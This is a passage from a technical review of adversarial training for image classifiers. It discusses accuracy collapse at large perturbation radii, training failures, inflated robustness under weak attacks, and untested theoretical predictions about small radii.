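A linear model's weights drop to zero at a finite radius. Liu and colleagues prove this for multiclass classifiers, but their proof needs convexity and does not extend to networks. A simpler argument covers any model at a large enough radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, so a constant prediction is optimal. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 127/255 and 255/255. Its accuracy never rose above 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

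Networks also collapse at much smaller radii, where a better solution than a constant exists but training can fail to find it. On MNIST, Shaeiri and colleagues could not train from random weights once ε exceeded about 0.35, and starting from a network trained on clean data did not help. But when they started from a network trained at ε = 0.3, five epochs at ε = 0.4 gave 98% clean accuracy and 90% under attack. On CIFAR-10, going from 8/255 to 32/255 in the same way gave only 33% and 16%, which is still better than guessing.

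Liu and colleagues describe how training gets stuck. At large radii, the gradients near the random starting weights are small, so the network hardly moves during the first 2,000 steps. In a narrow network, all the units in one layer can also stop responding to any input. The output is then constant, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. Raising the radius ε gradually prevented training from getting stuck in small networks that failed with a fixed ε of 0.4. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023), which uses three CIFAR-10 classes, a larger network helped only at the smallest radius shown, and networks trained at larger radii generally did no better than guessing.

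Weak attacks can hide a collapse in a network's accuracy under attack. Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.5 that seemed to reach 80% accuracy under attack, which is impossible against a perfect adversary. Stronger attacks reduced this to between 14% and 20%. Training had minimised the network's loss against a poor adversary rather than the adversarial risk.

### Which predictions have been tested

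Lunk and colleagues' experiments support the theory's predictions that adversarial training shrinks input gradients and that an ℓ∞ attack makes them sparser while an ℓ2 attack does not. Their results on a two-dimensional dataset also support the prediction that adversarial training selects short boundaries when several classifiers minimise the clean risk equally well, but only on a problem built to have such ties. The collapse at very large radii also fits the theory, but the critical radius in experiments depends heavily on the starting weights and the schedule.

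None of these experiments tests the quantitative predictions for small radii. The first-order formula implies that the minimiser moves a distance proportional to ε and that the clean risk rises in proportion to ε². Lunk and colleagues' networks kept nearly the same accuracy at small radii, which is compatible with the second prediction, but accuracy is not the training loss, and they did not fit a power of ε. Fine-tuning at radius 1/255 produced losses of up to 14%, which looks like evidence against the second prediction, but those runs were probably far from a minimum. The experiments also don't test the predicted direction of movement, −H⁻¹g, or whether exact fitting ends abruptly at a threshold radius, as Ribeiro and colleagues found in linear regression.

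One could test the proportional shift directly by making several copies of one trained network and continuing to train them at ε = 0 and at a range of small radii, with the same training examples in the same order. If the theory holds, halving ε should halve the average change in the outputs. Training more copies at ε = 0, with the examples in a different order, would show how much the outputs change without any adversary.
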